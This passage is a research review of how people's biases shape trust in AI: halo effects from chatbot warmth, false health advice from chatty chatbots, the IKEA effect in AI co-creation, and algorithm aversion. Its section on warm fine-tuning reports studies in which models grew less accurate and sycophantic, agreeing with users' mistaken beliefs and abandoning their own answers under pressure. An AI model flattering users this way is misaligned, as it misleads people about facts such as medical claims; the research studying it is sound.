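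Most of the students asked said, wrongly, that their liking for the teacher had not affected their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Chatbot users may be just as mistaken about why they trust a chatbot, which is a reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people fill a gap in their knowledge by assuming that a nice person has other nice traits. In the strong form, liking someone changes how people judge traits they can see or hear for themselves, as with the teacher's looks. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness can't assess the answer independently, so a halo there would usually be the weak kind. The person would be guessing that a friendly chatbot is also accurate, and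 how bad that guess is depends on whether friendly chatbots are more accurate.

*She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) defines the effect slightly differently, as information about one trait influencing the perception of another, often irrelevant one. Under either definition, a proper test changes one trait, holds the other constant and asks people to judge the constant one. A correlation is not enough, because people who like their chatbot and think it accurate may simply be using an accurate chatbot.

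The two traits should also be unrelated, which is hard to arrange. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who believed a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher than students who believed he was cold did. But warmth may actually help a teacher teach. A patient chatbot may likewise explain things better than a curt one, though a cheerful greeting doesn't make its statements more accurate.

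### A conversational chatbot with false health advice

In the experiment *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether people trust a more conversational chatbot more even when it is wrong. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a prompt from a list, received false information in reply and rated the chatbot's credibility. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

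Liao and Sundar randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with a more or a less conversational style. They combined each style with one of four arrangements for checking the answer:

- no means of checking;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a button that participants could click to check the information;
- the same kind of button, which they had to click before going on.

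Participants found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational chatbot. The warning icon alone did not reduce their trust. Nearly half of those who could click a button to check the information did so. Only those who clicked trusted the chatbot less, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

People who choose to check may be more sceptical from the start, so the optional button can't show how much the checking itself achieved. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but a check also gives people new information about whether evidence supports an answer, so it is sensible for them to trust a chatbot less when it has just failed one. The experiment also never tested a chatbot that was right, so it can't show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, or whether a successful check would raise their trust in a true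 answer.

Liao and Sundar attribute their result to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. They do not call it a halo effect. In their account, people start with a prejudice against machines, and a conversational style removes some of it. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, they proposed instead that a conversational style strengthened the sense of dealing with a social presence. Both explanations may be true, but the evidence for each is indirect because the experimenters varied the chatbot's style, not people's beliefs about machines.

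A comparison with a human adviser, which Liao and Sundar didn't include, could help separate the explanations. If people also believe a chatty human more than a terse one, prejudice against machines can't be the whole reason. Liao and Sundar's explanation also leaves unexplained a step that looks much like a halo effect. Someone might reasonably conclude from a lively conversation that a machine can respond to feelings, but liveliness is no reason to believe what the machine says about ginger.

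### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe first impressions of people in terms of warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in a chatbot by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. Each of 58 participants, most of them young, talked to all nine combinations about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships, and rated each combination on scales from 1 to 7. Another 57 participants talked to versions that differed in empathy.

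| Rating | Change when warmth rose from minimal to maximal | Change when competence rose from minimal to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Competence | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no significant change |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Warmth mostly made the chatbot seem more human. The first two rows come close to a direct test of the halo effect, because each trait also raised ratings of the other. For every point that the instructions added to rated warmth, rated competence rose by about 0.14 points. For every point they added to rated competence, rated warmth rose by about 0.29 points.

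Even these small spillovers may not be due entirely to the halo effect. The instructions covered the content of the replies as well as their tone, so a model told to be warm may also give more thorough help. A model told to be incompetent gives useless replies, which can easily seem unfriendly. Participants also rated one version after another, which probably made the differences in competence easy to notice. Warmth might have more influence on people who use a single chatbot and have no such comparison.

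*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, similarly found that perceived expertise and ethical risk were the strongest predictors of trust in ChatGPT, while human-likeness was not a significant predictor. However, the students were reporting their own reasons and impressions, and the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study misjudged theirs.

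### The same answer in a friendlier tone

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether warmth changes what people do, which neither the ratings nor the survey shows. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 wrote neutral answers to six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A warm version kept the content almost identical but added "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words, emojis and a friendly offer of more help. Each of 199 participants saw three right and three wrong answers from one of the two versions, and could use a search engine or any other source.

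When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it, enough to raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But when the chatbot was right, the warm style raised the odds of agreement almost as much, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may simply have made people more inclined to agree, whatever the answer, as a halo effect would. Over all six questions, warmth had no significant effect on agreement or on the number of correct answers.

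Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers elsewhere. Eighty-two participants consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Participants' general trust in chatbots predicted how often they checked much better than the chatbot's tone did. The "neutral" version already scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one and may have missed the effect of a cold one.

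The same three researchers got a contrary result in a larger experiment. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm. The warm version greeted users, praised their questions and used emojis. The assistant also varied in whether it explained its points with examples from the user's work or hobbies.

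The neutral assistant without personal examples was the most persuasive, measured by changes in people's confidence in the experts. Warmth or personal examples alone made the assistant less persuasive. Combining them restored some of its influence, but made it no more persuasive than the plain version. Neither feature had a detectable effect on decisions. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Evidently, the assistant's arguments, or the fact that it spoke last, mattered far more than its manner.

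Friendliness can also be useful in itself. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people used either a friendly or a direct chatbot to find an embassy on a map. Those with the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the communication and found the embassy more often. The friendly chatbot also repeated its instructions when people seemed confused, so this extra help may explain the better results. A third group, which clicked through written directions without a chatbot, did best.

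### Whether warm chatbots make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warmer chatbots were less accurate, which suggests that warmth is a poor reason to trust a chatbot more. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, with the content meant to stay the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five language models on these replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

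On average, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm models also agreed more with users' mistaken beliefs, a tendency called sycophancy. Users who are sad and mistaken probably also welcome a warm reply.

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the new material. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates changed by anywhere from an increase of 3 percentage points to a decrease of 13, which suggests that the warm style caused the damage. The 2025 preprint of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports that instructing a model to be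 warm, without further training, had weaker and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65% with both. Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to the mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

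The two control experiments conflict, since training on cold replies did little harm in one and training on unaltered replies did a lot in the other. Model size may be part of the reason. At least two of Shi's three models were small, with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Ibrahim's group used only larger models for the cold training, and noted that small ones may lose general ability more easily when fine-tuned.

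When Shi and colleagues also trained their models on material that resembled the tests, warm training lowered scores only slightly on most of the tests. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models' honesty scores fell, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. Training that used a warm tone only for emotional support, and a direct, firm or professional tone elsewhere, gave higher honesty scores than uniform warmth in every case. Warmth still seems to reduce honesty, even if it does not explain most of the errors that Ibrahim's group found.

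The cause matters less to users than whether warmth and accuracy go together. In tests by Shi and colleagues, telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm cut its score on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised Llama's score in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its score in medical reasoning. A friendly tone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and if Ibrahim and colleagues are right, it is a misleading one. Both groups trained or instructed models to be warm, so their results don't show whether the warmer of two commercial chatbots is less accurate.

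### From one right answer to the next

A good impression can also spread from one task to another. Someone who has watched a chatbot solve a difficult equation may trust it with a question about tenancy law. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed participants a question that a person or a language model had answered rightly or wrongly, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

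Participants were better at predicting people than at predicting language models. Human abilities tend to go together, so anyone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. Inferring one ability from another is a sound rule of thumb for people, but it fails with a model whose strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern. The inference still has more basis than the one about the Belgian teacher, because a correct answer is at least some evidence of competence, whereas a pleasant manner is no evidence of how good an accent is.

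The halo effect can make a better model more dangerous. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to use them for. Frequent failures put people off a weak model, but when a strong model impresses them on some questions, they rely on it for others that it gets wrong. Newer models are right far more often than GPT-4, but that does not remove the problem, because it depends on which questions they still get wrong.

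*The Decision to Verify* found that people's sense of how hard a question was for a chatbot was also a poor guide to whether to trust its answer. Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but less accurate when it was right, and overall they were slightly less accurate than those who thought the question was easy for it. However, participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

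Bouyzourn and Birch found that students trusted ChatGPT much less to supply references than to write code or summarise texts. Yet of all the tasks, trust in its references correlated most strongly with overall trust. They read this as a sign of automation bias. It could equally be a halo effect, with a good general opinion of ChatGPT extending even to its weakest skill. Or students who had received sound references may have come to trust it more in general. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

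### One failure and a whole category

The halo effect can also be negative, with one bad trait lowering judgments of the rest, as happened when the teacher acted cold. A bad impression of one machine can also spread to another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) told people that either an algorithm or an official had made a mistake in a public service, such as allocating a benefit wrongly. They then asked how likely a different algorithm or a different official was to fail. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, people generalised more readily from one algorithm to another than from one official to another.

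The researchers trace this to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. They distinguish it from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Because the study included human officials for comparison, its finding is more informative than those of most experiments on warmth, which had no human comparison. But participants judged the government systems from descriptions, without having used them.

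Whether the inference is a mistake depends on how much the systems have in common. Two benefit offices may use unrelated software, so a fault in one is little evidence of a fault in the other. Chatbots from different companies learn from much the same text and can share errors, as when several of them named the wrong car for the same character in an Italian comedy. Someone who has seen one chatbot fail on an obscure question may therefore be right to distrust a second chatbot on it, but would have little reason to distrust a hospital's scheduling program.

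### Attractive faces and humanlike robots

The best-known halo comes from physical beauty. In a 1974 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Landy and Sigall asked male students to evaluate an essay. Although the students could have judged the essay on its merits, they rated it higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive one had, especially if the essay was poor.

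In *What Is Beautiful Is Still Good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested the halo effect by applying an AI beauty filter to photographs of 462 people and asking 2,748 participants to rate the faces. Participants rated the same people as more attractive, intelligent and trustworthy with the filter than without it. This is a clean test because the filter changed only the picture. However, the participants were judging people, so the experiment does not show that anyone thinks a good-looking chatbot is intelligent.

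Gulati and Oliver nevertheless cite it and Nisbett and Wilson's experiment when they write that users infer a chatbot's competence from its fluency, politeness or attractive interface. Neither source measured how people judge machines. The claim is plausible, and the experiments on warmth give some support to the part about politeness, but the part about attractive interfaces is still a prediction.

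A robot with a more humanlike face doesn't always make a better impression. Mathur and Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners*, collected pictures of 80 real robots' faces, from plainly mechanical to almost human. People disliked faces that were nearly but not quite human, a dip known as the uncanny valley. Participants also entrusted less money to these robots in an investment game. A robot's face gives no information about how it will handle money, so this resembles the halo effect and its negative form, and it affected decisions as well as ratings. However, the participants saw only pictures, and people who had worked with a robot for a week would have better evidence for judging it.

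Most chatbots have no face. Gulati and Oliver suggest, without offering data, that companies may leave it out on purpose, because a visible face or pair of eyes could make users feel less anonymous and less willing to confide in the chatbot or accept its guidance. If they are right, an attractive avatar could make a chatbot seem more competent but also reduce how much people tell it.

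## Valuing what one helped to make: the IKEA effect

The IKEA effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one helped to make it. It is named after the Swedish furniture company, whose customers assemble much of what they buy. People who use an image generator or a writing assistant also do part of the work, and this can change what they think the result is worth.

### Storage boxes, paper cranes and Lego

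Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, gave 52 students a plain black storage box. Some assembled it, while others received it ready-made and could inspect it. Everyone then bid for the box. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. A bid therefore affects whether people buy but not what they pay, so they do best to bid exactly what the box is worth to them.

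Builders bid 78 cents on average, while non-builders bid 48 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 out of 7, compared with 2.50 for non-builders. The boxes were identical and left no room for personal taste, so builders can't have bid more because their boxes suited them better.

In another experiment, people folded an origami crane or frog and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Other people bid only 5 cents for the same creations, but 27 cents for ones that experts had folded. The folders might have known that others would think little of their work and bid high just to avoid losing it. Norton and colleagues therefore asked 14 more students to fold a crane, bid for it and guess what the average student would bid. The students guessed 21 cents, slightly more than the 19 cents they bid themselves.

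The third product was a Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces. The 118 participants worked in pairs, each person with a different set, and bid for both their own set and their partner's. The higher bidder paid what they had bid.

| What both partners did | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received a ready-made set | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built a set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built a set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

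Only the people who had built a set and left it standing bid significantly more for their own than for their partner's. Those who had taken theirs apart could have rebuilt it quickly, yet they bid about half as much for it. Building may have made Lego more appealing in general, since the builders bid more for their partner's set than people with ready-made sets did. The gap between a person's two bids is therefore a better measure of the IKEA effect than the bid for their own set. The gap was 42 cents for the builders and 6 cents for people with ready-made sets.

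In the last experiment, 39 students worked on a storage box, but some had to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average, and those who had to stop bid 59 cents. This shows that people value finished work more than unfinished work. It doesn't show whether unfinished work adds any value, because nobody received a ready-made box for comparison.

### Effort, competence and ownership

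People may value what they made because they want to justify their effort to themselves. In a 1959 experiment, Aronson and Mills had women go through an initiation before joining a discussion group. The more embarrassing the initiation, the better the women rated the group, although the discussion was dull. But effort alone does not explain the IKEA effect, because people who built a Lego set and then took it apart did the most work and did not bid the most. Norton and colleagues therefore add that completing a task makes people feel competent, and that the finished object is evidence of their success. They pursued this idea in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (2012).

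Ownership is the main rival explanation. People often ask more for a thing simply because they own it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. They can also feel that something is their own whether or not they legally own it, which is called psychological ownership. Norton and colleagues doubt that ownership explains their results, because the people who took their sets apart had handled them longest and still bid less than the builders. That argument isn't decisive, because taking a set apart may also weaken the feeling that it is one's own, and the experiment measured bids, not feelings. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) confirmed that people pay more for what they assemble and pointed to psychological ownership as the mechanism.

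Pelled (2023) combined 45 studies in a meta-analysis, *When labor leads to persuasion*, and found that people who had put work into a product valued it on average 0.57 standard deviations more than people who had not. If valuations in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen maker would value the product more than a randomly chosen non-maker about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Pelled also found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.38 standard deviations, which lowers the 66% to about 61%.

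In the 13 studies that measured psychological ownership, effort raised valuations more where it also strengthened people's sense of ownership. Pelled found no such pattern for feelings of competence, but only four studies measured them. Marsh and colleagues, who studied children aged three to six, had concluded that the link between a creation and the child's self-image mattered more than ownership.

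Pelled suggests that effort may matter only because it triggers a sense of ownership, in which case the IKEA effect is a form of the endowment effect. If people value the effort itself, an AI tool that saves effort will tend to make the result worth less to them, but if they value the sense of ownership, making a few meaningful choices might be enough to preserve it.

What people make with a chatbot is also usually digital, and the evidence for digital products is mixed. Pelled found a difference of 0.63 standard deviations for digital products that people had customised. For those they had not customised, the difference was 0.29, which was too uncertain to show an effect. Fink and Geldman, in one of the studies Pelled reviewed, found that people who had built a piece of software would pay no more for it than people who had not. In seven studies of 3D-printed objects, where the maker might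 only have to press a button, the average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. This was smaller than for other products, but there were too few studies to show that the gap was real.

### Images and texts made with an AI

Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024) tested the effect with an AI image generator in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*. In their online experiment with 174 people in Germany, participants valued images more when people had put more effort into creating them with the AI. Mehler's dissertation, *Influencing Factors on the Adoption of AI* (2025), includes the study and reports that participants also followed the same procedure to produce text. Mehler concludes that companies may get more people to adopt AI by encouraging collaboration than by aiming only for automation.

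Unlike someone assembling a storage box, someone who puts more work into describing a picture to an image generator can steer the result towards what they had in mind. A picture that fits their wishes better is worth more to them even without any bias, so a link between effort and value can't by itself distinguish the IKEA effect from a better fit. Asking strangers to value the pictures wouldn't help much, because strangers don't share the maker's wishes. A better test would give everyone the same final picture, however much work they had done, just as Norton and colleagues used identical boxes.

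Better fit did play a part in a similar experiment with text. *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration* (Nemeth and Czuprak, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which people created a text with ChatGPT. Earlier studies had failed to find the IKEA effect in text generation, so the researchers combined all the conditions known to produce it. Participants in the IKEA group considered their text better and would pay more for it. Paying more for a text one prefers is reasonable, so the higher price is weak evidence of bias. Because the trial combined several conditions, it also can't show which of them raised the price.

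The same participants were also more satisfied with ChatGPT and would pay more for the application. This matters more for trust than the price they put on the text, because people will use the application again for other tasks. But people have good reason to think well of a tool that has just helped them write a text they like. The IKEA effect would have to explain any increase that remains when the texts are equally good.

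### Robots that people put together

Sun and Sundar (2016), in *Psychological importance of human agency*, tested whether setting up a robot makes people like it more. Their 80 undergraduate participants used a small humanoid desktop robot. Half set it up themselves, which included adding a battery and preparing the programming software (Penn State, *Some assembly required to boost robot ratings*). The other half watched a researcher demonstrate the process. Everyone then spent five to ten minutes getting the robot to say greetings and dance.

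People who had set up the robot tended to rate both it and the interaction more highly. They also reported a greater sense of ownership and accomplishment, which statistically accounted for part of the higher ratings. But setting up the robot was also a burden, and people who found it too difficult gave lower ratings. If a robot is awkward to set up, frustration could therefore lower its ratings more than the owner's pride raises them.

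The comparison with a demonstration is a strength, because both groups saw how the robot worked. The evidence about frustration is weaker because Sun and Sundar did not randomly give some people a more frustrating robot. People who were already uncomfortable with machines may have found the assembly harder and also liked the robot less. The study also measured opinions after a few minutes of use, which are weak evidence of whether people would follow a robot's advice.

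*Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023) describes another experiment, in which 40 people spent about 45 minutes assembling a robot dog from Lego parts, either alone or with a partner. Beforehand, they watched a video of the finished dog and answered 12 questions about their empathy for it. On a scale from 12 to 60, their average score rose from 34.85 before the assembly to 38.40 afterwards. The increase came mainly from questions about imagining the dog's point of view. Empathy for the other participant in the room did not change.

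Everyone in this experiment built a robot, so it can't show that building caused the increase. Participants also operated the finished dog for a few minutes, and they might have felt more for any robot they had just spent an hour with. Norton and colleagues had suggested that sharing the labour might make each person less attached to the result, but Tsumura and Yamada found no significant difference between people who worked alone and people who worked in pairs. With only 20 people in each group, they could have missed a small difference.

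### When the AI does more of the work

People who built a robot dog with another person seem to have valued it no less for the help, but help from an AI can reduce how much people value their work or feel that it is theirs. Pflanzer and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Consumer Valuation in User-Design*, compared people who designed a product with a generative AI tool and people who used a traditional design tool. Those who used the AI valued their own design less, apparently because they could take less credit for the accomplishment. In *Support Or Substitution*, an experiment with 136 people, access to ChatGPT improved problem-solving performance but reduced psychological ownership of the result, even when participants received guidance on writing prompts.

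Mehler's dissertation includes a similar finding about programmers. In an experiment with 161 experienced coders, each did one task with ChatGPT and one without. Those who wrote new code found the task less meaningful with ChatGPT, rating it 3.88 out of 7 against 4.35, and this was linked to feeling that they had put in less effort. Those who searched existing code for errors felt almost no difference. ChatGPT graded all the code and gave higher marks to the work done with its help. The researchers checked a random selection of the grades and generally agreed with them. The coders rated the meaning of the task, which may not change in the same way as the value of the finished code.

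People can also feel more ownership if they contribute more to the prompt. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, had 29 people write prompts from which a language model generated short stories. The participants used three versions of the program:

- a normal version, with a button that sent the prompt at once;
- a version in which they had to hold the button down for up to 60 seconds, and for less time the more they had written;
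- a version in which they had to move a slider up and down up to 225 times, and again less often the more they had written.

People who wrote at least 150 words did not have to wait or move the slider, while a 15-word prompt required 203 slider movements. Both obstacles led people to write longer prompts and feel more ownership of the story, but also made the work more tiring and frustrating. Everyone used the normal version first, so practice may explain some of the increase. Joshi and Vogel had found the same link between prompt length and ownership in an earlier experiment, in which they assigned prompt lengths from 3 to 150 words.

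In some experiments, working with an AI made people value a product more or feel more ownership of it, while in others it did the opposite. The experiments compared different things, and their results are consistent if people feel that a product is theirs to the extent that they can credit the result to themselves.

| Study | Smaller personal contribution | Larger personal contribution | What was higher with the larger one |
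|---|---|---|---|
| Mehler and colleagues | Less effort with an image generator | More effort with an image generator | Value of the image |
| Joshi and Vogel | Short prompt for a story | Longer prompt for a story | Psychological ownership |
| Pflanzer and Spann | Design with an AI tool | Design with a traditional tool | Value of the design |
| *Support Or Substitution* | Solving problems with ChatGPT | Solving problems without it | Psychological ownership |

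On this account, writing a long prompt gives people more sense of ownership than writing a short one, but less than doing the whole job themselves. But length can't be all that matters. In a second experiment with 30 people, Joshi and Vogel showed AI suggestions for expanding the prompt. People wrote even longer prompts but felt no more ownership, perhaps because the added ideas were not theirs. Other researchers they cite found that people felt less ownership when they received suggestions of whole paragraphs rather than single sentences, and more when they worked the suggestions into the text by hand.

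The account was put together after the results, and it combines separate measures that may not always agree: how much people would pay for a text, how far they feel it is theirs, and whether they claim to have written it. Draxler and colleagues, also cited by Joshi and Vogel, had people use an AI to write postcards. When the AI wrote the whole message, people felt little ownership but did not name the AI as the author, which the researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect. People could do this while remembering which words came from the AI. They also sign shop-bought cards without claiming to have written the printed verses.

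Feeling less ownership of a text does not necessarily put people off using AI. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people felt less ownership when the AI wrote a text than when it edited theirs, yet they would accept lower pay in return for its help. Someone who has to write a dull report may prefer not to feel ownership of it.

### From valuing a product to relying on it

Someone proud of a text they wrote with an AI may use it without checking it, or may check it more carefully because it carries their name. The IKEA effect alone doesn't predict which. Customising a chatbot doesn't necessarily make people trust it more, either. Wald and colleagues, as summarised by Tsumura and Yamada, found no direct effect, though seeing the chatbot as humanlike played a part.

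In the best-known study linking participation to reliance, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that letting people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, reduced their algorithm aversion and made them more willing to use the algorithm.

A small adjustment can do only limited harm. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are wrong by 10 points on average, and a person's own forecasts by 15. If the person can change each of the algorithm's forecasts by at most 2 points, the average error can't exceed 12 even if every change is for the worse, which is still better than the person would do alone. Chatbots have no such limit, so a user can keep asking for changes until they get the answer they wanted, and a sycophantic chatbot will make that easy.

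It is doubtful that this is the IKEA effect. People in the forecasting experiments chose whether to use the algorithm before adjusting any of the forecasts the choice applied to, so they had not yet put work into those forecasts. The prospect of having some control is a simpler explanation. The IKEA effect might strengthen their commitment once they have made the adjustments.

Helping to compose a text could also change what a person believes. Pelled proposes that people who assemble a persuasive message, such as one about health, come to value it more and therefore agree with it more. Valuing the message more is an ordinary IKEA effect, but Pelled considers the increase in agreement less certain, because people change their attitudes less readily than their opinion of their own work. Assembling a text also interrupts reading, which tends to make the text less convincing. But someone busy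 putting sentences together has less attention left to think of objections.

An AI co-writer that keeps suggesting arguments for one side leads the writer to read more of those arguments than someone writing alone would. A change of opinion could then come from the arguments rather than from the writer's effort or pride. Comparing writers with people who only read the finished text would show whether composing it has a further effect. Even if it does, writers might have changed their minds for a good reason, because writing had made them think the question through.

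The experiments on AI and the IKEA effect described here mainly measure prices, ratings, performance and feelings of ownership, so they don't show whether people check an AI's output less because they shaped it. Researchers could test this by letting some people shape a text, giving others the same text ready-made, hiding the same errors in both, and counting how many each group finds. The extra work of shaping a text might even make people more careful. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people wait before they saw an AI's suggestions encouraged them to think more analytically about the suggestions and reduced overreliance.

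## Risk, loss and the rejection of algorithms

Many people turn down an algorithm that forecasts better than they do, though they are more willing to use one if they can adjust its forecasts. Their attitude to risk may partly explain this rejection. A risk-averse person might prefer a certain £40 to a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing, although the toss is worth £50 on average. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. It can lead someone to refuse a coin toss that would either win them £110 or lose them £100.

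Research on risk and AI covers two easily confused questions. One is how people's attitudes to risk affect whether they use an AI, if at all. The other is whether an AI changes the risks its users take in other decisions, such as bets or investments. A cautious person might refuse to consult a robot, or might consult it and then gamble more because it encouraged them.

### Why an erratic forecaster can appeal

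In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found that people preferred forecasters whose performance varied more, other things being equal. Risk aversion alone should lead people to prefer algorithms, which are usually more consistent than humans. Dietvorst and Bharti attribute the preference for variability to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger than the difference between forecasts off by 10 and 12.

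Suppose that the felt cost of an error is its square root. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then has a felt cost of √4, or 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has an average felt cost of

(√0 + √10)/2 ≈ 1.58.

Someone who feels errors this way will prefer the human, even though the human's average error is 5 and the algorithm's is 4. The two would feel equally bad only if the human's misses reached 16, which would make the human's average error 8, twice the algorithm's.

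This explanation implies that people will reject algorithms most often where outcomes are hard to predict. Nobody can beat a good algorithm when the outcome follows a fixed rule, because its forecasts are almost exactly right. But if chance plays a large part, even the best possible algorithm is usually slightly off, while a person might get lucky. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, describes how the two researchers tested this. They gave people forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty and an algorithm that always followed the best strategy. As uncertainty rose, more people chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. In another experiment, people would pay more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same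 average performance and expected earnings.

Dietvorst (2025) added 16 studies in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*. In one, 501 people predicted the output of a "number machine" from three inputs. Over 20 practice rounds, they saw their own prediction, a model's prediction and the right answer. They then chose whether their own next prediction or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 minus 10 cents per unit of error. For half of them, the model was always off by 1. For the rest, it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Choosing either model would earn 90 cents on average, but only 36.0% of those who saw the consistent model chose it, compared with 51.4% of those who saw the variable one.

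People's own predictions were off by 1.77 on average, which would earn about 82 cents. Judged by the bonus, refusing either model was therefore usually a mistake, and more people refused the consistent one. But in a quiz that pays only for exact answers, a forecaster who is sometimes perfect is the better choice, so preferring one is not a bias.

People will accept a somewhat larger average error for a better chance of being exactly right, but not one nearly five times as large. In another of Dietvorst's studies, 92% of 504 people chose a model that was always off by 1 over one that was exactly right in two cases out of ten and off by 4 or 8 in the others. The square-root rule predicts this choice, because the average felt error is 1 for the first model and about 1.93 for the second.

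A representative survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors*, found no link between people's risk preferences and their acceptance of algorithms' errors in three domains, and no sign of diminishing sensitivity. The survey measured how many errors people would accept, whereas Dietvorst's experiments varied how far a forecast was from the true value. Someone may care less about each additional degree of error in a temperature forecast without caring less about each additional person wrongly refused a loan. Diminishing sensitivity is therefore better established for numerical forecasts than for decisions about people.

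### Losing confidence after a mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and used facts from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model used the same facts. Before the main task, one group saw how 15 of their own forecasts turned out, another saw how 15 of the model's did, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

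People would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own. Yet those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing a human's mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human in any of the studies that tested this. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

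The effect was smaller in a second task, in which people ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers and made almost twice as much error as the model. In one of the two studies that used this task, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better. The other, larger study, with 1,036 participants, found the effect in that group.

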